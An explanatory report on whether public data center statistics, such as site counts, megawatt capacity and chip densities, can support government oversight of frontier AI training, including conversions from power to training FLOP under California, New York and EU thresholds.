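# Data center statistics as a basis for AI compute governance

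## What does a data center's capacity have to do with overseeing AI training?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer hardware along with its power, cooling and network supply. The term covers anything from a room with a dozen servers to a campus that draws as much power as a medium-sized city. Most data centers run websites, banking, email, video streaming and file storage, and have little to do with artificial intelligence (AI). But the companies that build the most capable AI models also depend on data centers. To train such a model, they run computations on tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, during which the model learns from data. Only a large industrial site can power and cool that many chips in one place.

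Few data centers are large enough for a frontier training run, meaning one at or near the largest scale of its time. Some researchers have therefore proposed that governments oversee frontier training partly by tracking those sites. Whether public statistics are good enough for this depends on what they measure, and most measure electrical power.

### What a megawatt figure measures

A data center's basic unit is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Technicians stack servers in racks, and network switches connect them to each other and to the internet. The rest is supporting infrastructure: transformers to lower the grid's high voltage, batteries and diesel generators in case the grid fails, and cooling equipment to remove heat.

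A data center has two power figures, both in megawatts (MW). IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone. Facility power also includes what cooling, power conversion and other infrastructure draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, puts the infrastructure's share at 10 to 40 percent of a site's consumption, and as little as 5 percent at the most modern sites.

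Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, assumes a PUE of 1.4 for AI sites at peak load, so a site with 100 MW of facility power would have about 71 MW of IT power. Switches and management computers use some of that, leaving about 63 MW for the servers, of which the AI chips use about 41 MW. Epoch AI took these ratios largely from Nvidia's specifications for one family of chips, and real sites will differ.

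Electricity used over a year is a third quantity, because it also depends on how hard the site works. The example site would use 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh) if it ran at full load for all 8,760 hours, and 0.44 TWh if it averaged half load. Half is realistic. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assumed that data centers use about 50 percent of their grid connections on average, since operators keep spare capacity for failures and maintenance. They warn, however, that documentation is poor. Their total for American data centers in 2024 was 192 TWh, which is an average draw of about 22 gigawatts (GW) from connections for roughly 44 GW. Inferring capacity directly from annual consumption can therefore understate it by a factor of two.

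Smith and colleagues point out that people use "capacity" both for the IT load that engineers designed a building to serve and for the grid connection its owner has requested, which covers the whole facility plus a margin.

From here on, "large" describes a facility with more than 100 MW of facility power, and "mid-sized" describes one with 10 to 100 MW. Other writers use different thresholds; Pilz and Heim call everything above 10 MW large. A conventional data center has a capacity of around 10 to 25 MW, according to *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). An AI-focused site can reach 100 MW or more, and then uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, according to *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, a Down To Earth news report on the IEA's work.

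### Chips, FLOP and fast networks

AI developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). If a run takes 10^26 FLOP, one chip sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would need 10^11 seconds, or more than 3,000 years, to complete it. Twenty thousand such chips would finish in about 58 days if they lost no time to coordination.

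In practice, chips training an AI model together lose some computing time to communication. Each chip processes a share of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips have to exchange results repeatedly before they can continue. With slow connections, they would spend much of their time waiting. Developers therefore keep the chips close together and spend heavily on the connections. An industry expert told Pilz and Heim that networking equipment for an AI cluster can cost almost as much as the computing hardware.

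*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, whose servers alone draw more than 25 MW. If developers learned to spread a training run over many distant sites, it would be less closely tied to a single building and, as Sastry and colleagues concede, harder to detect.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert a mix of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips that would have the same total peak 8-bit performance. "8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers a chip works with; shorter numbers allow faster but less precise arithmetic. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion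 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000.

### Who owns the building, who owns the chips, who uses them

The industry sorts data centers by business model. Pew Research Center (2025) describes enterprise data centers as those that businesses own and operate for their own storage and computing, colocation data centers as those that rent out their facilities to other businesses, and hyperscale data centers as warehouse-sized sites for massive workloads. In colocation, customers install their own hardware, and the operator supplies space, power and cooling. The companies behind the biggest sites, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Cloud providers rent out computing over the internet, whatever type of building houses their chips.

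Sources disagree on whether a hyperscaler's own site is an enterprise data center. Pilz and Heim count it as one, and estimate that enterprise sites hold 50 to 70 percent of all hardware, though this figure is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* treats hyperscale as a separate category. It puts 74 percent of servers in hyperscale and colocation sites in 2023, which leaves about a quarter for everything else. The two figures seem contradictory mainly because Pilz and Heim's enterprise share includes Google's and Amazon's own sites, while the remaining quarter in the Congressional Research Service report does not.

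For oversight, the more useful division is by party. Pilz and Heim distinguish four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | User of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Company | Same company | Same company |
| Colocation | Colocation provider | Tenant | Tenant |
| Cloud, provider's own site | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud customer |
| Cloud, rented space | Colocation provider | Cloud provider | Cloud customer |

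In 2023 Google DeepMind trained its models on its parent company's hardware, which is close to the first row, while OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud. One expert told Pilz and Heim that Microsoft often rents colocation space when it enters a new region, so a single workload can involve three companies. An official who knows of a building may therefore know only the landlord. Epoch AI acknowledges that satellite images can also leave both the owner and the user of the chips unclear, though building permits sometimes help.

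The parties can also be in different countries. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and tried to identify each project's operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, or 48 percent when measured by investment value, which might give the US government some legal authority over sites abroad. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects.

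### From governing chips to counting buildings

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information, and once they are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the encryption algorithm RSA. Compute is physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make it easier to govern than data or algorithms.

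Computing power is detectable, because a big cluster needs a big building, a cooling plant, a grid connection and permits. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The chips also come from few suppliers. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data center graphics processors (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip.

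The argument also assumes that new capabilities tend to appear first in the largest training runs, because AI performance has improved fairly predictably as developers used more compute for training. And it assumes that training a model is easier to monitor than its use, because a finished model runs on far fewer chips than its training took, and someone who steals or downloads a copy can run it elsewhere.

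Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which compute policies are desirable, and they list ways in which such policies could fail or do harm. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching a given capability. A specialised model can be dangerous even if its training took little compute. Close monitoring of data centers threatens privacy and trade secrets, and might concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. Their main proposal is to limit controls to industrial-scale compute and address small-scale risks with other tools. That limit is sensible for a policy on frontier training, but it also means that an overseer can learn almost nothing about the danger from small models by counting large sites.

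Pilz and Heim had already applied this reasoning to data centers in July 2023. They argued that AI systems need compute, which data centers house and make usable. A survey of data centers can therefore show which actors can train large models, and rules for data centers might help keep that training responsible. They measured capacity in megawatts because operators rarely publish the performance of their hardware, which makes power capacity one of the best substitutes available.

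A data center's power capacity is a rough substitute for its compute. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so two sites with equal power can differ widely in compute, and a site may hold no AI chips. Pilz and Heim thought that only a small fraction of the sites above 10 MW hosted a considerable AI cluster. That fraction has probably risen since. The IEA's satellite tracking, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, indicates that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months.

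### Who compiles the figures, and for whom

Most data center statistics are collected for purposes other than AI oversight. Research firms such as IDC, Omdia, 451 Research and Synergy Research Group sell market data to equipment makers, operators and investors. Property brokers such as CBRE track leasing because their clients are data center landlords and tenants. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers for reliability, gathers figures on their efficiency. Berkeley Lab and the IEA publish openly, mainly for energy supply planners.

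These sources depend on one another. Berkeley Lab's model starts from IDC's figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, and the IEA (2024) said its model also relied on IDC data. An error in IDC's data could affect both models, so agreement between Berkeley Lab and the IEA is weaker confirmation than it looks. Analysts who track chip shipments estimate them from manufacturers' reports, factory output, memory production and sales revenue, which they convert into units using estimated average prices. When Smith and colleagues compared successive releases, they found that forecasts of AI chip shipments for 2030 had dropped by as much as half.

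Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers comes closest to what an overseer would want. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced this open database, which tracks individual AI sites using satellite images and permits, and lists policymakers among the intended readers, along with the public, researchers and investors. The database concentrates on the largest AI sites, so its coverage (the share of all facilities, or of all AI compute, that a dataset includes) is limited by design.

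### Informing a policy or triggering a duty

How good the data must be depends on how a government uses them. It can use capacity figures to inform policy, by estimating how many sites could host a frontier training run, where they are, how large they are, and how many inspectors it would need. Or it can write a capacity threshold into law, so that sites above it have a legal duty, such as registering or reporting large customers.

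Rough figures are often enough for the first purpose. If some site estimates are 20 percent too high and others 20 percent too low, the national total may still be close, and the remaining error would be unlikely to affect a decision to set up an inspectorate. Sastry and colleagues think public information can usually show which companies and countries have a lot of compute, but they call it too coarse to rely on alone. They point to US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, which required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters.

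A legal duty applies to a particular company at a particular site, so a small error can decide whether that company must comply. Suppose a law set a threshold of 100 MW. A site with 75 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 has 105 MW of facility power, so it would be above the threshold if the law counted facility power and below it if the law counted IT power. Epoch AI's rule of thumb groups buildings less than 10 km apart, so it would normally treat two 60 MW buildings with AI chips and a common owner, five kilometres apart, as one data center. A local permit office might well treat them as two. The law would also have to specify whether the landlord, the owner of the chips or the user must comply.

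*Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy paper on electricity use from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to require standardised reporting that separates IT equipment from cooling and power delivery, and training from inference (running finished models). An overseer who wanted to impose duties based on capacity would need at least those distinctions for every site near the threshold, and the names of the chips' owner and user, all reported by someone legally responsible for their accuracy.

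## How many data centers are above 100 megawatts, and how many are mid-sized?

A legal duty that starts at 100 MW could affect fifty sites or several hundred, and there is no official list. Cleanview, a company that tracks American data centers, says no government database exists, so it builds its own list from public records. Pilz and Heim made the first systematic global estimate in 2023. They estimated that about 140 data centers were above 100 MW and about 400 were between 10 and 100 MW, both in facility power. Later counts range from 99 to more than 2,000, mostly because their compilers counted different things.

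### How Pilz and Heim arrived at 140

Pilz and Heim started from what four American companies had published about their own sites. Meta reported 17 data centers in the United States, and Google reported 24. Amazon's cloud division listed 29 sites as "data center location" in a compliance certificate, and Microsoft listed 14 as "Microsoft data center". Pilz and Heim took these labels to mean each company's largest sites. The four counts total 84.

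They assumed that at least 80 percent of the 84 had more than 100 MW, which gives 67. They assumed that China had half as many, which brings the total to about 100. They added about 40 more for companies such as Apple and Oracle and for large colocation sites, of which they had found scattered reports. They thought it 70 percent likely that the true number was between 110 and 225.

Only the figure of 84 comes from documents, and the sites' sizes can't be determined from the companies' labels. The 80 percent rests on conversations with industry experts and on individual projects that Pilz and Heim had looked at. They also did one calculation, for Meta, which reported adding 6,400 MW of power to the grid. They assumed this was renewable capacity that delivered 33 percent of its rated output on average, which would be about 2,100 MW, or 124 MW for each of the 17 sites. They treated the result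 as a lower bound because Meta probably bought most of its electricity from existing plants. It is also low because 124 MW would be an average draw, and a site's capacity is higher than its average draw. But an average doesn't show how many of the 17 sites passed 100 MW, and a figure for Meta is weak evidence about Amazon or Microsoft.

Pilz and Heim cite no source for the Chinese share and do not itemise the last 40 sites. Together, these make up 73 of the 140. The same method would give 107 if China had no large sites, 174 if it had as many as the four American companies, and about 115 if the 80 percent were lowered to 60. Nearly all of these variants stay within the published range, so the total is fairly stable as an order of magnitude, but it is an estimate rather than a count.

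Pilz and Heim then checked the result against the electricity use of the world's data centers, which averaged about 45,000 MW. They thought it unlikely that large sites accounted for more than half of that, or 22,500 MW. If the average large site has a capacity of 200 MW and runs at half load, it draws 100 MW, so there could be at most 225 such sites, which is also the top of their range.

The check rules out a count in the thousands, but two of its four inputs, the 50 percent share and the 200 MW average, are guesses. The half-load assumption has more support, since Smith and colleagues later used the same figure for American data centers. A bigger problem is that, according to a footnote, about a third of the 45,000 MW went to cryptocurrency mining in 2021. Without the mines, the same calculation allows only 150 large sites, barely more than Pilz and Heim's central estimate and well below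 the top of their range.

### Their figures for smaller sites

The estimate for mid-sized sites has much less support than the one for large sites. Pilz and Heim put the number at about 400, with a wide 70 percent range of 225 to 1,100. They wrote that it follows from their estimate for large sites but gave no calculation, and the only outside support was an industry expert who thought the order of magnitude was right. They also gave a range of 335 to 1,325 for all sites above 10 MW, which they got by adding the low ends and the high ends of the ranges for large and mid-sized sites.

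Pilz and Heim also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. For comparison, they divided the number of entries in each of two directories of colocation sites by 0.4, assuming that colocation makes up 40 percent of all data centers. This gave world totals of about 5,500 and 21,000. However, the 40 percent appears to come from estimates of colocation's share of hardware. They say that most enterprise sites are about a tenth the size of a colocation site, so colocation's share of sites is probably well below 40 percent, and the world total correspondingly higher. The larger directory, from 451 Research, had more than 8,500 entries in March 2023. It now has more than 13,000, though these include hyperscale sites and crypto mines. A total in the tens of thousands is still plausible. The total matters little for frontier training, because almost all of these sites are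 far too small for it.

### Hyperscale sites

The market research firm Synergy Research Group counts data centers by operator. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) reports that 19 large cloud and internet companies were running 1,136 data centers at the end of 2024. The firm's newest figure, from *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*, is 1,360 at the end of 2025.

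That is almost ten times Pilz and Heim's 140, but "hyperscale" has no fixed size. Pilz and Heim call the term poorly defined and say it usually refers to the major cloud companies and their sites above 10 MW. Synergy counts both owned and leased sites and leaves out small "points of presence", but gives no minimum in megawatts. Its list can therefore include a fairly small site because Microsoft leases it, and omit a much larger one because Synergy doesn't track its operator.

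The list of companies also changes. In March 2025 Synergy Research Group expected 130 to 140 new hyperscale sites a year, but its count rose by 224 in 2025. Companies may have built faster than it expected. However, it was tracking 21 companies by August 2026 (Synergy Research Group, *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking of Hyperscale Data Center*, 2026), so some of the increase may come from a wider definition.

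Most sites on lists of large data centers are probably mid-sized. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) covers almost 1,500 planned large data centers worldwide, from all operators, including colocation firms and enterprises. Almost half are in the United States, where they would add about 45 GW of IT power. The average American site would therefore have a little over 60 MW of IT power, or roughly 75 to 85 MW of facility power, which is below 100 MW even during an AI construction boom.

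Synergy's figures imply about 1,000 hyperscale sites at the end of 2023 (the 1,136 minus the 137 that opened in 2024). Half a year earlier, Pilz and Heim had estimated only about 540 sites above 10 MW, a figure meant to cover all operators. If most of Synergy's sites exceed 10 MW, the estimate of 400 mid-sized sites was too low, and the true number was near the top of the range or above it. The gap could also arise because Synergy counts separate buildings where Pilz and Heim counted whole campuses. Both explanations are probably partly right, but Synergy's published material doesn't show how much each contributes.

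### What sizes American data centers have

*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) gives a distribution of sizes based on individual sites, which neither Synergy nor Pilz and Heim offer. It covers only the United States and was written to study the industry's carbon emissions. Guidi and colleagues merged a list from the commercial directory Baxtel with data from other online listings and matched the addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap. After excluding crypto mines, they had 2,132 data centers that operated between September 2023 and August 2024.

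The median site had a capacity of 4.5 MW, while the mean was 13.75 MW. The largest site had 325 MW and the smallest only 0.04 MW. Guidi and colleagues had capacity figures for 1,795 of the sites. They estimated the other 337 with a machine learning model that relied mainly on floor area and explained 77 percent of the variation in capacity.

The mean is three times the median, which indicates that a minority of the sites has most of the capacity. The smaller half of the sites, at no more than 4.5 MW each, can account for at most 4,800 MW, or 16 percent of the sample's total of about 29,300 MW. At most the other half, 1,066 sites, can be above 10 MW. An overseer who ignored everything below 10 MW would miss more than half of the sites but a much smaller share of the capacity.

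Guidi and colleagues report that their sample covers 78 percent of American data centers, but the directory they cite lists 2,990, which would put coverage at 71 percent. EPRINC, an energy research organisation, counted 2,602 operating American sites in 2024 and called its figures provisional. Counts of American data centers for roughly the same year can therefore range from 2,100 to 3,000. EPRINC also listed 407 sites under construction or planned, with a total capacity of 19,270 MW. These sites average 47 MW, more than three times the average in Guidi and colleagues' sample.

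Guidi and colleagues' estimate of electricity use, 193 TWh a year, almost matches that of Smith and colleagues. But Guidi and colleagues assumed that the sites run at 75 percent of capacity rather than half, so their total corresponds to about 29 GW of capacity instead of 44 GW of grid connections. The agreement on terawatt-hours therefore does little to show how many sites exceed a threshold in megawatts.

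### Announced and unfinished sites

Companies have announced more large sites than Pilz and Heim estimate already exist. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) identifies 377 campuses above 100 MW that companies announced publicly from early 2021 to the end of 2025, including 127 in 2025. Of the 377 campuses, 174 are in North America, 90 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 113 in Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, including China.

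Of the 250 projects announced from 2021 to 2024, only 12 percent, or about 30, had early phases in operation. Another 37 percent were still in planning or development, 48 percent were uncertain, delayed or stalled, and 3 percent had been cancelled. Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposed sites, and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that operators will use only a quarter of the planned power. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the power used by sites that open at less than full size, and it assumes an 11,000 MW scheme in Amarillo, Texas, is as likely to succeed as a 150 MW one. Still, using announcements to count future sites is likely to overstate their number by a factor of two.

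The proposals have also become much larger, averaging 500 MW from 2021 to 2024 and more than 1,400 MW in 2025. Companies added 84 proposals in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026). The plans are spreading to other regions, with North America's share of the proposed power falling from 80 percent in 2025 to 64 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026).

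Epoch AI's directory is closer to an inventory of physical sites. It includes a planned AI data center only once construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The directory had 75 entries in early August 2026, when Epoch AI updated *AI Data Centers* (2026), and 99 by late November. Some of that growth is new construction, and some is sites Epoch AI had not yet found or researched in August.

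Epoch AI estimates that the 99 sites have a total of 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, an average of about 206 MW of facility power per site. Fewer than 99 of these sites are above 100 MW today. Some have less than 50 MW, including a cluster of about 17 MW that xAI runs in part of a shared building in Atlanta, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data. More of the sites will be above 100 MW when they are finished, since Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if they will reach about 100 MW of IT power at full buildout. It uses a lower limit abroad and misses some sites, especially smaller ones. In early September 2026 the tracked sites had about 13.3 GW of IT power, and finishing the planned buildings would bring them to 35.7 GW.

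### Why the counts disagree

| Source and date | What it counts | Size limit | Status | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Heim, 2023 | Sites worldwide | Above 100 MW of facility power | Operating | About 140 (110 to 225) |
| Pilz and Heim, 2023 | Sites worldwide | 10 to 100 MW of facility power | Operating | About 400 (225 to 1,100) |
| Synergy Research Group, end of 2025 | Sites of large cloud and internet companies, owned or leased | None in megawatts; smallest sites left out | Operating | 1,360 |
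| Guidi and colleagues, 2023–24 | American data centers of all types except crypto mines | None | Operating | 2,132 |
| Uptime Institute, 2021–25 | Publicly announced campuses worldwide | Above 100 MW of power demand | Mostly planned | 377 |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | AI sites, mostly American; nearby buildings grouped | About 100 MW of IT power when complete; lower abroad | Operating or under construction | 99 |

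Counting by building rather than by campus can change a site's size class. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, China, has six buildings and 169 MW of IT power in the data that Globaia republishes. Epoch AI treats it as a single large site. Counting by building would instead give six mid-sized sites of about 28 MW each. Guidi and colleagues worked from addresses, so the result in their sample depends on how many addresses a campus has and how Baxtel listed it. Counting by building lowers the number of large sites and raises the number of mid-sized ones, and Synergy's figures differ from those of Pilz and Heim in the same direction.

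The choice between IT power and facility power matters less, and only for sites near the threshold. Epoch AI's threshold of 100 MW of IT power corresponds to about 120 MW of facility power at a hyperscaler's site, where Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2, and to 140 MW elsewhere. A site with 110 MW of facility power therefore counts as large under Pilz and Heim's threshold but not under Epoch AI's.

The sources differ most on planned capacity. Uptime lists Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 7,000 MW, the size Meta and its partner announced, and Cleanview lists it at 6,500 MW at full build-out. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power in 2028. Cooling and power conversion can explain only a few hundred megawatts of the difference. The rest is presumably capacity that Epoch AI did not yet have enough evidence to include. All three figures could be correct for their own purposes, but if Epoch AI's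 projection holds, an inspector visiting in 2028 would find a site about a quarter of the announced size.

### Using the 2023 figures in late 2026

The estimate of 140 large sites in 2023 is still reasonable if it is given with its range. No later count has measured the same thing, so none contradicts it. The estimate of 400 mid-sized sites is less reliable, and Synergy's figures are a reason to prefer the upper half of that range.

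Both figures are out of date. We can roughly update the one for large sites with Uptime's list, which begins in 2021 and so probably overlaps little with the sites that Pilz and Heim had in mind. Adding the 30 or so listed projects that have at least one phase running to the original 140 gives about 170 large sites at the start of 2026. Some of those projects may not have reached 100 MW yet. But companies do not announce every project, and some sites that were mid-sized in 2023 will have grown past the threshold, so the true number could easily be above 200. If developers eventually build half of the 377 proposals, as Uptime expects, the total would pass 300. All these totals are at least as uncertain as the original estimate of 140.

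Pilz and Heim's estimate of the limit on growth has held up better than the counts. They thought the industry could hardly grow by more than 40 percent a year, even if demand for AI surged, because of shortages of grid power and equipment. Hyperscale capacity, the fastest-growing part of the industry, grew by 36 percent in the year to August 2026, according to Synergy Research Group.

The "above 100 MW" class now includes sites of very different sizes. Pilz and Heim assumed an average of 200 MW for the class, and the largest site in Guidi and colleagues' sample had 325 MW. In early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had 1,037 MW of IT power. With a PUE of 1.2, that is more than 1,200 MW of facility power, about six times the average Pilz and Heim assumed. Later that month, Epoch AI estimated that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had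 1,246 MW of IT power, up from 946 MW a few weeks before. The five largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory had 28 percent of the total IT power.

In 2023, Pilz and Heim considered mid-sized data centers, those of 10 to 100 MW, the most likely to house an AI cluster. Their example was Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer with about 13,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a capacity of around 10 MW. Many mid-sized sites still run AI, but the five largest sites in Epoch AI's directory each have more than 600 MW of IT power. An overseer could still use the 2023 counts to judge whether a register of large sites would have hundreds or thousands of entries. To find the sites that matter most for frontier training, it would need the capacity of each site, and probably a separate class for those above 500 MW.

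## How much AI training could a site of a given size do?

Laws that single out the most powerful AI models do so by training compute, in FLOP, whereas data center statistics come in megawatts. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but operators rarely publish all the numbers that go into it:

Training compute (FLOP) = facility power ÷ PUE ÷ power per installed chip × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × duration

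Dividing facility power by PUE gives IT power, and dividing that by the power each installed chip needs gives the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves.

### From 100 megawatts to FLOP

A site with 100 MW of IT power, or 120 to 140 MW of facility power at the PUEs Epoch AI assumes, has room for about 69,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Pilz and Heim cite a capacity of 10.2 kW for Nvidia's server with eight H100s, or 1.275 kW per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies server power by 1.14 to account for network switches and other equipment outside the AI servers. This ratio is based on expert advice and the design of a newer Nvidia system, and it raises the IT power needed per H100 to 1.45 kW.

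An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that speed, but only for a mode called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. Epoch AI halves the data sheet's figure because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity. The 69,000 chips together have a peak of 1.36 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a run achieves 35 percent of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

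A site with 100 MW of facility power, on the boundary between mid-sized and large, has less than 100 MW of IT power and could do 2.6 to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of training.

Leaving out the overheads raises the estimate noticeably. Pilz and Heim calculated that a typical new data center of 20 MW could host about 16,000 H100s. They divided the full 20 MW by the power of the servers, and called this a simplified estimate. With a PUE of 1.4 and the allowance for switches, the same site has room for about 9,800.

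### Utilisation and number format

The 35 percent utilisation is the least certain number in the example. Chips in a training run lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and developers seldom report how much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what three AI companies had spent on training, and assumes a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. That range is for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections, so 35 percent might be less optimistic for H100s than its place at the top of that range suggests. Epoch AI used 30 percent when it estimated what newer Nvidia hardware could do.

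Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Utilisation is lower at this stage because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts. Denain and Wu give 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, without explaining the difference. At 10 percent, the example site would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, less than a third of the original result.

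The number format matters about as much. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assumed 16-bit numbers unless the developer had stated otherwise, which was the case for only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2. Frontier companies may have switched to 8-bit numbers earlier than the two Chinese developers in that sample, or developers may not mention using them.

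For 100 MW of IT power, filled with H100s that run for 90 days, the combinations give these results:

| Number format | Utilisation | Training compute | IT power needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 35% | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 27 MW |
| 8-bit | 30% | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 31 MW |
| 8-bit | 15% | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 63 MW |
| 16-bit | 35% | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | 54 MW |
| 16-bit | 15% | 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 126 MW |

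The highest result is almost five times the lowest for the same building with the same chips. By comparison, Epoch AI expects its estimates of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so even a perfect measurement of the site's power would leave most of the uncertainty.

Part of the effect of number format comes only from how operations are counted. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double the FLOP of a run on the same chips in the same time, but the model doesn't necessarily learn twice as much. TPP, the measure used in US export rules, adjusts for bit length, so an H100 scores about the same in either format.

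The example also assumes that nothing interrupts the run. Epoch AI estimates that the sites it tracks draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so 90 days at full strength is probably optimistic. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* argues that utilisation would also fall substantially in runs beyond roughly 10^28 FLOP, because moving data between and within chips would take longer than the arithmetic itself. That analysis assumed the chips and methods of the time, when the largest runs were about 100 times smaller than this limit.

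### The legal thresholds in megawatts

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the worked example's assumptions, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 27 MW of IT power, or 32 to 38 MW of facility power. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length needs about 3 MW of IT power.

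Mid-sized sites can therefore cross both thresholds. Under the most pessimistic assumptions in the table, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need a large site, but one of 10^25 FLOP would still take less than 20 MW of facility power. A register limited to sites above 100 MW would cover the likely locations of the very largest runs but miss many sites where a developer could train a model that these laws cover. Extending the register down to 10 MW would also add many irrelevant entries, because most mid-sized sites have no large AI cluster.

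The laws count the total compute used to train a model, however long training takes, so a smaller site can reach the same total by training for longer. With H100s and the original assumptions, a site with 10 MW of IT power would reach 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. A power threshold would have to be very low to cover every site capable of such a run, and how low would depend on how long a developer is willing to wait. Companies that compete on release dates probably won't wait a year, but a government programme or a less hurried company might.

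A 27 MW site would cost about $1 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate that an AI data center has a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Renting is much cheaper for a single run. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 40 million H100-hours, so it would cost $60 million to $120 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. A developer who rents may not appear in data center statistics.

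### Why a fixed megawatt line drifts

All of these figures are for the H100, which is no longer the best chip available. The first cluster at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis uses newer ones. A company filing described it as about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes to mean the power of the servers. On that reading, each chip needs 1.9 kW, about 50 percent more than an H100 with its share of the server. Epoch AI estimates that the cluster is equivalent to 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 per chip. Computing per watt is therefore about 70 percent higher than with the H100.

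As of its August 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e at 946 MW of IT power. Its later estimate of 1.48 million H100e at 1,246 MW gives almost the same number of H100e per MW. At that density, a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 16 MW of IT power, and one of 10^25 FLOP needs less than 2 MW.

Colossus 2 isn't the extreme case. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, gives compute and power for many sites in autumn 2026, and these differ considerably:

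| Site and main hardware | H100e per MW of IT power | 90-day run on 100 MW of IT power | IT power needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, Nvidia H100 | 690 | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 27 MW |
| New Carlisle, Amazon's own chips | 790 | 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 24 MW |
| Colossus 2, Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,180 | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 MW |
| Lake Mariner, Google TPU v7 | 1,400 | 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 MW |

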